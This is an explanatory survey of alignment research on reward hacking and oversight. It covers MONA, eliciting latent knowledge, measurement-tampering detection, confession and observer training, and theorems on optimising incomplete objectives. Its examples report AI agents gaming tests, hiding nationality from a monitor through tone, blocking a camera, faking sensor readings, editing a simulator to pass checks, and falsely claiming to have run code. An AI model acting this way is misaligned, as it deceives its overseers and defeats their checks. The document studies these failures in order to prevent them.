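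### Training on immediate reward plus approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid simulating consequences altogether. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return by an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in state $s_i$, the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

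$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right).$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a) \right).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much this action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happens afterwards.

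Suppose the town's agent can edit the map that inspectors use to check which pipes lie under roads, where they never dig. It falsely marks a pipe as under a road, then fits a clamp to it. Ordinary training reinforces the false entry because it helps the agent avoid a later penalty. Under MONA, the entry earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use in it gives no approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to learn the trick, even if the overseer never notices it.

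The clamp itself is a harder case because it saves €2,000 in a single step. Training ignores everything beyond the current step, so a penalty after a later dig no longer counts, and only the approval term can make the clamp unattractive. An overseer who knows that clamps corrode would subtract the expected €12,700 for the burst, and the agent would choose the sound repair. Without that knowledge, the overseer would approve the clamp.

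Farquhar and colleagues say MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, such as a flattering reply. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Rating each chatbot reply separately is already a short-sighted form of training, and GPT-4o's users were in effect overseers who approved too easily, so MONA would not have fixed the sycophantic update. Hindsight simulation might have, but only with a simulator that could predict how validation and flattery affect someone's life over the following weeks.

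### Code, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests it had never seen. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the set-up less natural.

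In a loan-decision task, the model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged these rewrites. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score barely changed, and it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

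In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone, so pressure from the monitor can't explain this. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

**Pushing boxes past a camera.** On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees the first box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalty can't exceed 0.5, and an agent that counts later rewards always gains by taking the detour for the second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network agent from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes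 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never did this, and it did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

In each environment, MONA removed the incentive the researchers had built in, without anyone having to recognise the trick. But the first two tasks had only two steps, and in the third the approval came from the values of a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to those values, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, which makes the camera trick more likely.

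### When approval depends on outcomes

Letting the task run on and looking at the result is a convenient way to calculate approval, but this kind of hindsight feedback can fail. Farquhar and colleagues give a concrete example from the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the tone affected the fixed copy's decisions.

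They also ranked ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides what to approve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task and asks whether the step would help | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The agent can use only plans that the overseer can understand |
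| Consults a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are almost those of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the world | The method is identical to ordinary training |

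Hindsight simulation is probably closest to the fourth row, since a simulated user acts on the assistant's advice and the evaluator sees the result. The assistant can't change the simulated product, but it can steer the user towards a purchase that will look good when the evaluator checks. For a single shopping decision, the designer mostly wants this steering. It becomes more dangerous when the agent takes many steps and can also affect what the evaluator will see.

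Heath began to test MONA with imperfect approval by replacing the perfect values in the camera task with small classifiers trained on examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. It does suggest that useful approval is hard to produce even on a four-by-four grid.

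### Approval-directed agents and the competitiveness objection

Paul Christiano proposed a similar idea in 2014, three years before the work on learning from human comparisons that he led. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. His case for it has three main parts:

- *Judging actions is easier than judging futures.* To give an agent the right goal, a designer has to say which distant outcomes are good. An overseer of an approval-directed agent only has to judge the next action, and can become more capable as the agent does.
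- *Fewer decisions are final.* An agent with the wrong goal may resist correction. An approval-directed agent would accept a change to its own design if the overseer approved of the change.
- *Mistakes do less harm.* If the overseer pays little attention, the agent will probably do mediocre work. It won't pursue a slightly wrong goal with all its ability.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates this idea from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the algorithms that Christiano hoped would make it work. Under IDA, people and AI assistants would together oversee each more capable agent. Someone can doubt IDA and still think that an approval-directed agent would be honest, because its supervisors would not want it to lie.

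The third part of the case assumes that overseers give sensible ratings. This is harder than it sounds when harm is rare, because ratings have to reflect how bad a result would be, as they do for the heater. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −1,000 for a collapse, the expected rating of crossing falls to 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

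Critics worry most about competitiveness. An approval-directed agent acts only on plans that look good to both it and its overseer, so its decisions are limited by the weaker of the two. An agent trained on results can use anything that works, including patterns nobody can explain. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but later agreed it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it, because no overseer would have approved it. If companies compete on results, those that restrict their agents this way may lose.

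One reply is that an overseer can approve of an action without understanding it, because similar actions have worked before. That recovers some of the lost performance, but approval then depends on the record of past outcomes and has the same flaws, like any other surrogate. In the town's old records, a firm bond was a good sign, so an overseer who relied on them would approve of the brittle resin.

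How much performance is lost by relying on approval also depends on how well people can measure results. In Go, the score is exactly what the player wants, so giving up Move 37 is a real loss. In the coding experiment, the measured reward was a poor proxy, and the MONA agent was better at the real task despite its lower score. But a customer who saw only the measured scores would have bought the other agent, so competition could still favour ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for more capable agents, and for uses where even a low rate of hidden failure is unacceptable. They did not recommend it for 2025 systems, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' tricks.

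The town would face the same trade-off with a new resin that costs €1,500 per repair, compared with €3,000 for a sound repair. A simulator built from old records would give a confident forecast for the resin, and evaluators would approve or reject it after seeing the simulated pipes. An overseer who judged each repair in advance could refuse because nobody knows how the resin ages. Refusing would spare the town hundreds of failed linings if the resin was brittle. But if it would have lasted fifty years, refusing would cost the town €255,000 a year at 170 repairs a year, and the town would never find out.

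## Asking the system what it knows about the unseen part

The agent that repairs the town's pipes may know more about them than the town does. It ordered every repair, so it has a record of which ones were clamps, and it may be better than any engineer at predicting how a resin ages. If the agent answered questions honestly, the town would need far fewer digs. An honest agent could still be wrong, for example if it forecast that a resin would last fifty years and the resin failed sooner. But honest answers would help wherever the agent's internal model contains facts that its evaluators can't observe.

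### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name and standard example. An AI system controls a vault full of sensors and machinery and has to protect a diamond. Its *predictor* takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for plans with high predicted ratings. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. If a plan ends with a convincing fake in the diamond's place, the footage looks just as good as if the diamond were safe.

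But the predictor presumably had to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict that footage. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers honestly, people can reject a bad plan without understanding how the theft works.

### Two reporters with the same training score

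The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about easy scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training.

The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred about the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the planned actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

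| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | no | yes |

The training data contain only scenes like the first two, because people would label the third wrongly. Both reporters get all of those scenes right, so training cannot select between them by accuracy. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the system will again search for plans that fool people. Any mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, as in Demski's labelling objection.

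### Labels from someone who knows the trick

Different training data might separate the two reporters. One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then labels the scene. Christiano and colleagues work through an example:

1. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to fake the footage.
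2. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe.
3. The operator labels the diamond as stolen. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this scene wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so training now favours the translator.
4. But another reporter could simulate a much more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It also gets the scene right, as it would with any trick that a human operator could devise.
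5. After training, the system finds an attack that isn't among the 100. It corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that people don't understand. Even the thorough person would find nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

An observer who checks three of the 100 weaknesses at random has a 3% chance of finding the right one, so the operator's labels would heavily penalise a simulator of ordinary observers. The simulator of a thorough person would incur no penalty, and it fails only when the system's plans go beyond human understanding.

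Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, so this penalty should favour the translator. Their counterexample is a thief who first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either question is settled can therefore finish earlier than an honest one.

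These counterexamples show only that a method can fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal for which they could construct one plausible failure. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), later offered prizes for new proposals. Some entrants suggested testing whether a reporter is useful for predicting people, as a human simulator should be. ARC's *ELK prize results* counters that a human simulator could be so scrambled that nobody could use it to predict people, and it would then pass as a direct translator.

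### What correct feedback can't guarantee

In 2026 part of this argument became a pair of theorems. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In symbols, the answer $y$ to a question about a hidden variable $Y$ is honest if

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y},$$

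where $P_A$ is the probability under the agent's own model of the world and $o$ is what the agent observes. The evaluator rewards an answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. A *robustly capable* agent is one that finds the highest-scoring policy under whatever conditions it meets. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such agents:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own.
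- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess. This assumes that the training method has no preference among robustly capable agents.

Suppose engineers label 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty, and always miss one kind of fault, which occurs in 20 of them. An agent that reports every fault scores 98% against these labels, and one that predicts the engineers' verdicts scores 100%. If the engineers leave those 20 pieces out of the training data, both agents score 100%, but they will give different answers on the next piece of code with that fault.

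The assumption in the second theorem matters a great deal, because real training methods do favour some solutions, often simpler ones, over others that score equally well. The theorem shows that correct feedback on easy questions can't guarantee honesty by itself, but it doesn't estimate how often the favoured solution is honest. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the pointers problem.

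If training tends to produce agents that imitate their evaluator's judgement, a designer could try describing a better evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, then describes an ideal evaluator after training. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting it. The value $s$ was the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and was described in the prompt. When $s$ was above 1, agreeing with a mistaken user earned more reward than correcting them.

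After training, the researchers gave the model a description of an evaluator with zero suggestibility. The model then wrongly accepted answers at an average rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions. The result was unstable, since the model learned to use the description properly in only six of nine training runs.

In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed 82.0% of the time before this training, 49.8% after training without labels, and 64.8% after training with them, so the labels prevented a little under half of the damage from the slanted articles. Randomly shuffled labels didn't help in either experiment, so a designer has to know how each evaluator falls short to describe that evaluator accurately, which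 isn't possible for mistakes that no one has noticed.

### Sensors that disagree

Another approach is to look for signs of tampering inside the network. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets for testing this. Each example has several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. In the *trusted* part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted* part, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome didn't occur, and the detection methods can't use the true answers.

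In the simplest dataset, short programs guard or rob a virtual vault. Three sensors check the contents for a diamond's shine, its hardness and its printed name. A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code forces the other two sensors to read as if the diamond were still there. In half of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, all three sensors indicated a diamond, and in a fifth of those the diamond was gone.

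Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers whose input is the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. They trained the first probe to detect tampering. If only some of the sensors indicate a diamond, something has probably interfered with them, so the probe learned to separate these cases from trusted ones and was then applied to cases where all the sensors indicated a diamond. They trained a second, the "dirtiness" probe, to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, hoping that fake successes would look least like the trusted ones. A third method removed information about the sensor readings from the activations before training a probe on trusted cases. A fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the model but left out the sensors' combined result in untrusted cases where they all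 indicated success.

The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that guard or rob a vault | shine, hardness and printed name | all four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | three checks by an auditor | the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
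| Texts revised under certain conditions | three properties of the revised text | the tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines |
| Functions that may contain errors | results of 5 to 10 tests | no method clearly beat the baselines |

The function dataset comes closest to a problem developers already have. One faulty function was supposed to add two numbers but doubled the first one instead, so it passed both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

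These were small models by current standards, and the researchers constructed the tampering themselves instead of training an agent to do it. The tampering probe also needs examples of clumsy tampering to learn from. The text and function datasets contained no strong evidence from failed attempts, and a very capable agent might not leave any either. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a strategy that doesn't require such examples. The strategy is to find the reason the predicted footage shows a diamond in scenes without tampering, then test whether the same reason explains the footage in a new scene.

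### An action and a report

Before the diamond example, Christiano had suggested training an agent to output a report $r$ with each action $a$, to help an overseer judge the action. Taylor and colleagues discuss this as *informed oversight*, using the example of a program that writes novels. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) explains that detecting plagiarism often means searching a large pool of texts, so an overseer may miss it even if they are much more intelligent than the program. The report could therefore list the works that the novel copies or refers to.

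It is unclear what a report would generally need to contain to be sufficient. A list of sources would expose plagiarism, but not a secret message. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that draws cats and hides an encrypted message in the least important bits of each picture, which would look random anyway. Without the key, no overseer, however intelligent, can tell these pictures from pictures with no message. A third kind of misconduct might need a different report again. A free-text report could cover anything, but the overseer would have to notice what it left out. If the town had made its agent state whether each repair was a clamp or a new section, true answers would have exposed clamps but not a brittle resin.

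Training has to reward actions that look good given the report, and also reward informative reports, even when they make the action look bad. If a single score covers both, disclosing a problem can lower it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method that separates the two. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 practised various tasks in ordinary reinforcement learning, but a quarter of the time it did a task and then reported whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy. Another language model judged the report, and the training reward in those cases depended only on the report's accuracy. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep its reward for the original misbehaviour.

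Suppose an agent earns 1 for cheating on a task and another 1 for a report that the judge accepts as accurate. If admitting the cheating cancelled the first reward, a confession would leave the agent with 1, while a denial that the judge believed would leave it with 2. With separate rewards, the confession also earns 2, so the agent gains nothing by denying. But if the judge can't detect the cheating, a denial still earns at least as much as a confession, and possibly more, because the judge may mark a true confession as false. Separate rewards remove the penalty for confessing, but they don't give the judge any new information or discourage the cheating itself.

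### Training a model to report on itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) studies language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The answers are hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, so its answers may reveal nothing a reader of the text couldn't have found. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a set of safety tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

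*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports better results from training a model to answer questions about itself. The researchers added a role called the *observer* to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant, but its training rewards only accuracy about the assistant's behaviour. Some training questions were about what the assistant would do with a given prompt, and the researchers found the right answers by running the assistant on that prompt. Others were about a hidden instruction the researchers had given the assistant, such as to talk like a pirate.

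They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that were not in its training, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. In one case the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when a user asked about it, but the observer correctly answered that the claim was false. AUROC here measures how well the observer separates cases of misbehaviour from innocent ones.

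| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| A more capable model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing a network with the assistant helps. The training also unexpectedly improved the results of asking the assistant directly, which then scored 0.892, though the researchers couldn't determine why.

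To see roughly what these scores mean in practice, suppose 200 of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, each method's scores for good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator accepts false alarms on 15% of the good runs. Asking the untrained assistant would then catch about 103 bad runs, and the observer would catch about 160. Either method would also flag 1,470 good runs, so fewer than one in ten of the observer's flags would be correct. The observer's flags are therefore too unreliable to establish that a run was bad, but they can help the evaluator choose which runs to audit, because a flagged run is about five times as likely to be bad as a randomly chosen one.

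The evidence comes from one model and yes-or-no questions, and the coding test had only 40 cases. The researchers didn't test models with hidden goals. All the training questions were about the assistant's own behaviour, which the researchers could check by running the assistant or looking up its instructions. An observer that does well on such questions may still fail to report a hidden fact about the world, such as whether the diamond is real.

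The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The town could use an observer's answers to decide where to dig. But if it penalised the agent for every repair the observer reported as a clamp, the reports would become part of the objective, and training would favour whatever kinds of clamp the observer missed.

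## Strong optimisation of incomplete objectives, and objectives that allow for ignorance

Digs, surrogates, simulations and an observer's answers would all help the town measure more of what it wants, but none covers everything. An agent that gets better at raising its score also gets better at exploiting whatever the score leaves out. In a passage that Taylor and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that a system optimising some of the variables in a problem will often set the others to extreme values. The town's clamps are a small example, since they lower the bill but make for repairs that don't last as long.

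### Two measured features and two unmeasured ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this observation as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state $s$ consists of $L$ features, and a person's utility $U$ rises with every one of them. The features compete for a limited resource, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every feature. The agent's objective rises with $J$ of the features, where $J < L$, and does not depend on the rest.

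Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue $A$, engagement quality $B$, content diversity $C$ and community well-being $D$, and they value the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so $A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2$ can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise $A + B$. The table shows how the four features change from a made-up starting point, assuming that none can fall below zero.

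| $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the total rises, because revenue and engagement were low and increasing them was worth losing a little diversity. After the second row, each further gain is worth less than the loss that comes with it. Between the last two rows the objective rises by only 1%, while the total falls by 1.9.

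An optimising agent can't settle on a state where an uncovered feature is still above its minimum. It could give up a little of that feature, use the resource to raise a covered one, and get a higher score. That alone doesn't make the result terrible, since the minimum may be tolerable. For the total value to fall below any level one cares to name, two conditions must hold:

- The possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
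- At least one uncovered feature can fall far enough.

The recommender in the table doesn't meet the second condition. Its features can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 14.14. The first condition fails if features can replace each other at a constant rate. If the value is $x + y$ and the resource limit is $x + y \le 10$, an agent that maximises $x$ can keep lowering $y$ without limit while the total stays at 10. Diminishing returns usually rule out exchanges like this that lose no value.

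### Covering every feature with the wrong weights

An objective that includes every feature, at least roughly, can still fail under strong optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves this after reporting Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out such objectives. A state is *efficient* if no feature can rise without another falling. If people value some efficient state at $\eta$ or less, there is an objective that rises with every feature they care about and still leads a strong optimiser to a state they value at $\eta$ or less.

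The recommender shows how much the weights matter. If its objective covers all four features but counts revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others, the state that maximises it has $A = 9.85$ and the rest at 0.99. The total is then 12.8, which is worse than if the objective had left out diversity and well-being. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that has accurate data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, but could still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

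Cross and colleagues also consider objectives that are right almost everywhere. A railway agent sets two switches, and one of the four possible settings makes two trains crash. If people rate no setting as perfect, an objective that is wrong only about the crash can give the crash the top score. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a single wrong rating is still enough to give a crash the top score. These results show that disastrous objectives exist close to good ones, but not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be fairly good.

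Designers often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, which may be a more common mistake than a single freak rating. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns $M$, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If being at the intermediate step earns only $M/20$ per move, the agent does better to stay there. If one full cycle takes 100 moves, for instance, pursuing the goal earns $M/100$ per move and staying put earns five times as much.

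### Holding the rest still, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the agent keep every feature the objective leaves out at its starting value. If the objective then ranks the features it includes as the person would, a higher score always means a better state. But this can prevent progress. In the recommender, diversity and well-being start at 7 each and use 98 of the 100 resource units, so the system can't raise both revenue and engagement above 1 without lowering diversity or well-being.

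The second remedy is to change the objective as the state changes. At each update, the person picks the features whose improvement is worth most per unit of resource. In the recommender these are always the smallest, so $A + B$ is the right objective until all four features reach 5. The designers should then stop the system. The guarantee assumes that the agent gives up an uncovered feature only to raise a covered one, and that it doesn't change the world much between updates.

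Combining the remedies gives the best result, even though the objective never covers more than two features at a time. The designers first let the system trade $A$ against $C$ while it holds $B$ and $D$ still, which brings $A$ and $C$ to 5. They then do the same with $B$ and $D$ and reach the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state in general, if value and the resource limit vary smoothly.

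### How much a safe objective has to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe for a very capable agent. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only what happens and not how the agent brought it about. What happens can be a whole history of future observations. Their argument has four premises:

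1. *Acting without any information is nearly harmless.* An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. Let $V_0$ be the best average value that such a policy can achieve.
2. *Skilful pursuit of an unrelated objective is harmful.* An *uninformed reward function* also contains no information about either, like an untrained network that assigns scores to images. A superintelligent robot would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The best average value this achieves, $\bar V$, is close to 0 and far below $V_0$.
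3. *Any particular outcome is hard to guarantee.* The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment can bring it about. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. It is very small.
4. *There are no shortcuts.* The value of one outcome says nothing about the value of another, or about which outcomes are attainable.

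Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between $\bar V$ and $V_0$. To stay above the threshold, the agent's reward function $\hat r$ must carry at least this much information about the true one, $r^*$:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value under the uninformed reward function, and $D$ measures in bits how different two biased coins are, given their chances of landing heads. $D$ grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because that outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective also has to identify about $1/p$ alternatives.

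Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but there are too many others to list in advance. An agent that made random changes would probably never get one accepted.

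The strength of the conclusion depends on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ at 0.001 and an attainability of one in a billion, $D$ is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which isn't an impossible amount of training data. Marklund and colleagues envisage much larger numbers, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But $D$ reaches a terabyte only if $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is around 1 in $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$. The proof doesn't show whether anything in the world is that extreme, so that remains a matter of judgement.

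The fourth premise is also doubtful, because someone who knows that one blackout is bad knows a lot about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, where $p$ becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that $p$ would still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems unlikely for a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which an agent could reach in many different ways. If the agent could achieve it 90% of the time, the factor $1/p$ would be about 1.1. People's values also aren't independent of what is attainable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) itself notes that people evolved to want oxygen on a planet that has it.

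Their other main result concerns limits on capability. They let the agent choose a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected proxy reward}) - D(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and $D$ again measures the difference between distributions. A larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some objective and some $\lambda$ above zero for which the agent does better than $V_0$, provided that the uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. This makes a middle level of optimisation look attractive, and developers already apply limits of this sort by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by ending training early. The theorem doesn't tell them where to stop, however.

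### If the objective can change, or can score actions

The argument applies to objectives that are fixed in advance and depend only on results, but an objective need not have either property. It can score actions, as when an agent learns to imitate people or when an overseer approves each step, as in MONA. The power company could penalise any edit to the simulator, whatever the test results, but it would have to think of that rule beforehand or have an overseer who recognises a bad edit. As with MONA, scoring actions also makes it harder to get results that nobody yet knows how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer.

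Many current agents don't quite fit the model either. Developers train them for a limited time and then deploy them with fixed parameters, so the agents don't explicitly maximise anything while they work. Some researchers worry that such agents may still behave as if they were maximising something, and Marklund and colleagues leave that question open.

The more general reply is that people can correct an objective during use. A designer can respond to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about results it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. The designer then doesn't need to supply every bit in advance. Marklund and colleagues consider this approach promising, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy shows how it can succeed with an objective that is always incomplete.

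But that remedy assumes the person sees the full state at every update. Suppose the recommender raises revenue and engagement by 0.5 a month each, so that the total value peaks in month 8. Designers who measure all four features every month will stop the system in time. If diversity and well-being take six months to measure, the designers won't learn about the peak until month 14, and both features will have reached zero soon after month 12. A faster agent leaves even less time, and the town's fifteen-year delay would let thousands of clamps accumulate before the first correction. The remedy also requires the agent to leave people able to change its objective, which it may have a reason to prevent.

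### Choosing for the worst case

Since corrections can come too late, a designer may want an objective that allows for ignorance from the start. Feedback often leaves several objectives possible, as when a photograph didn't show whether the toys belonged in the cupboard or the bin. One rule is to score each plan by its lowest value under any objective that is still possible, and to choose the plan with the highest score.

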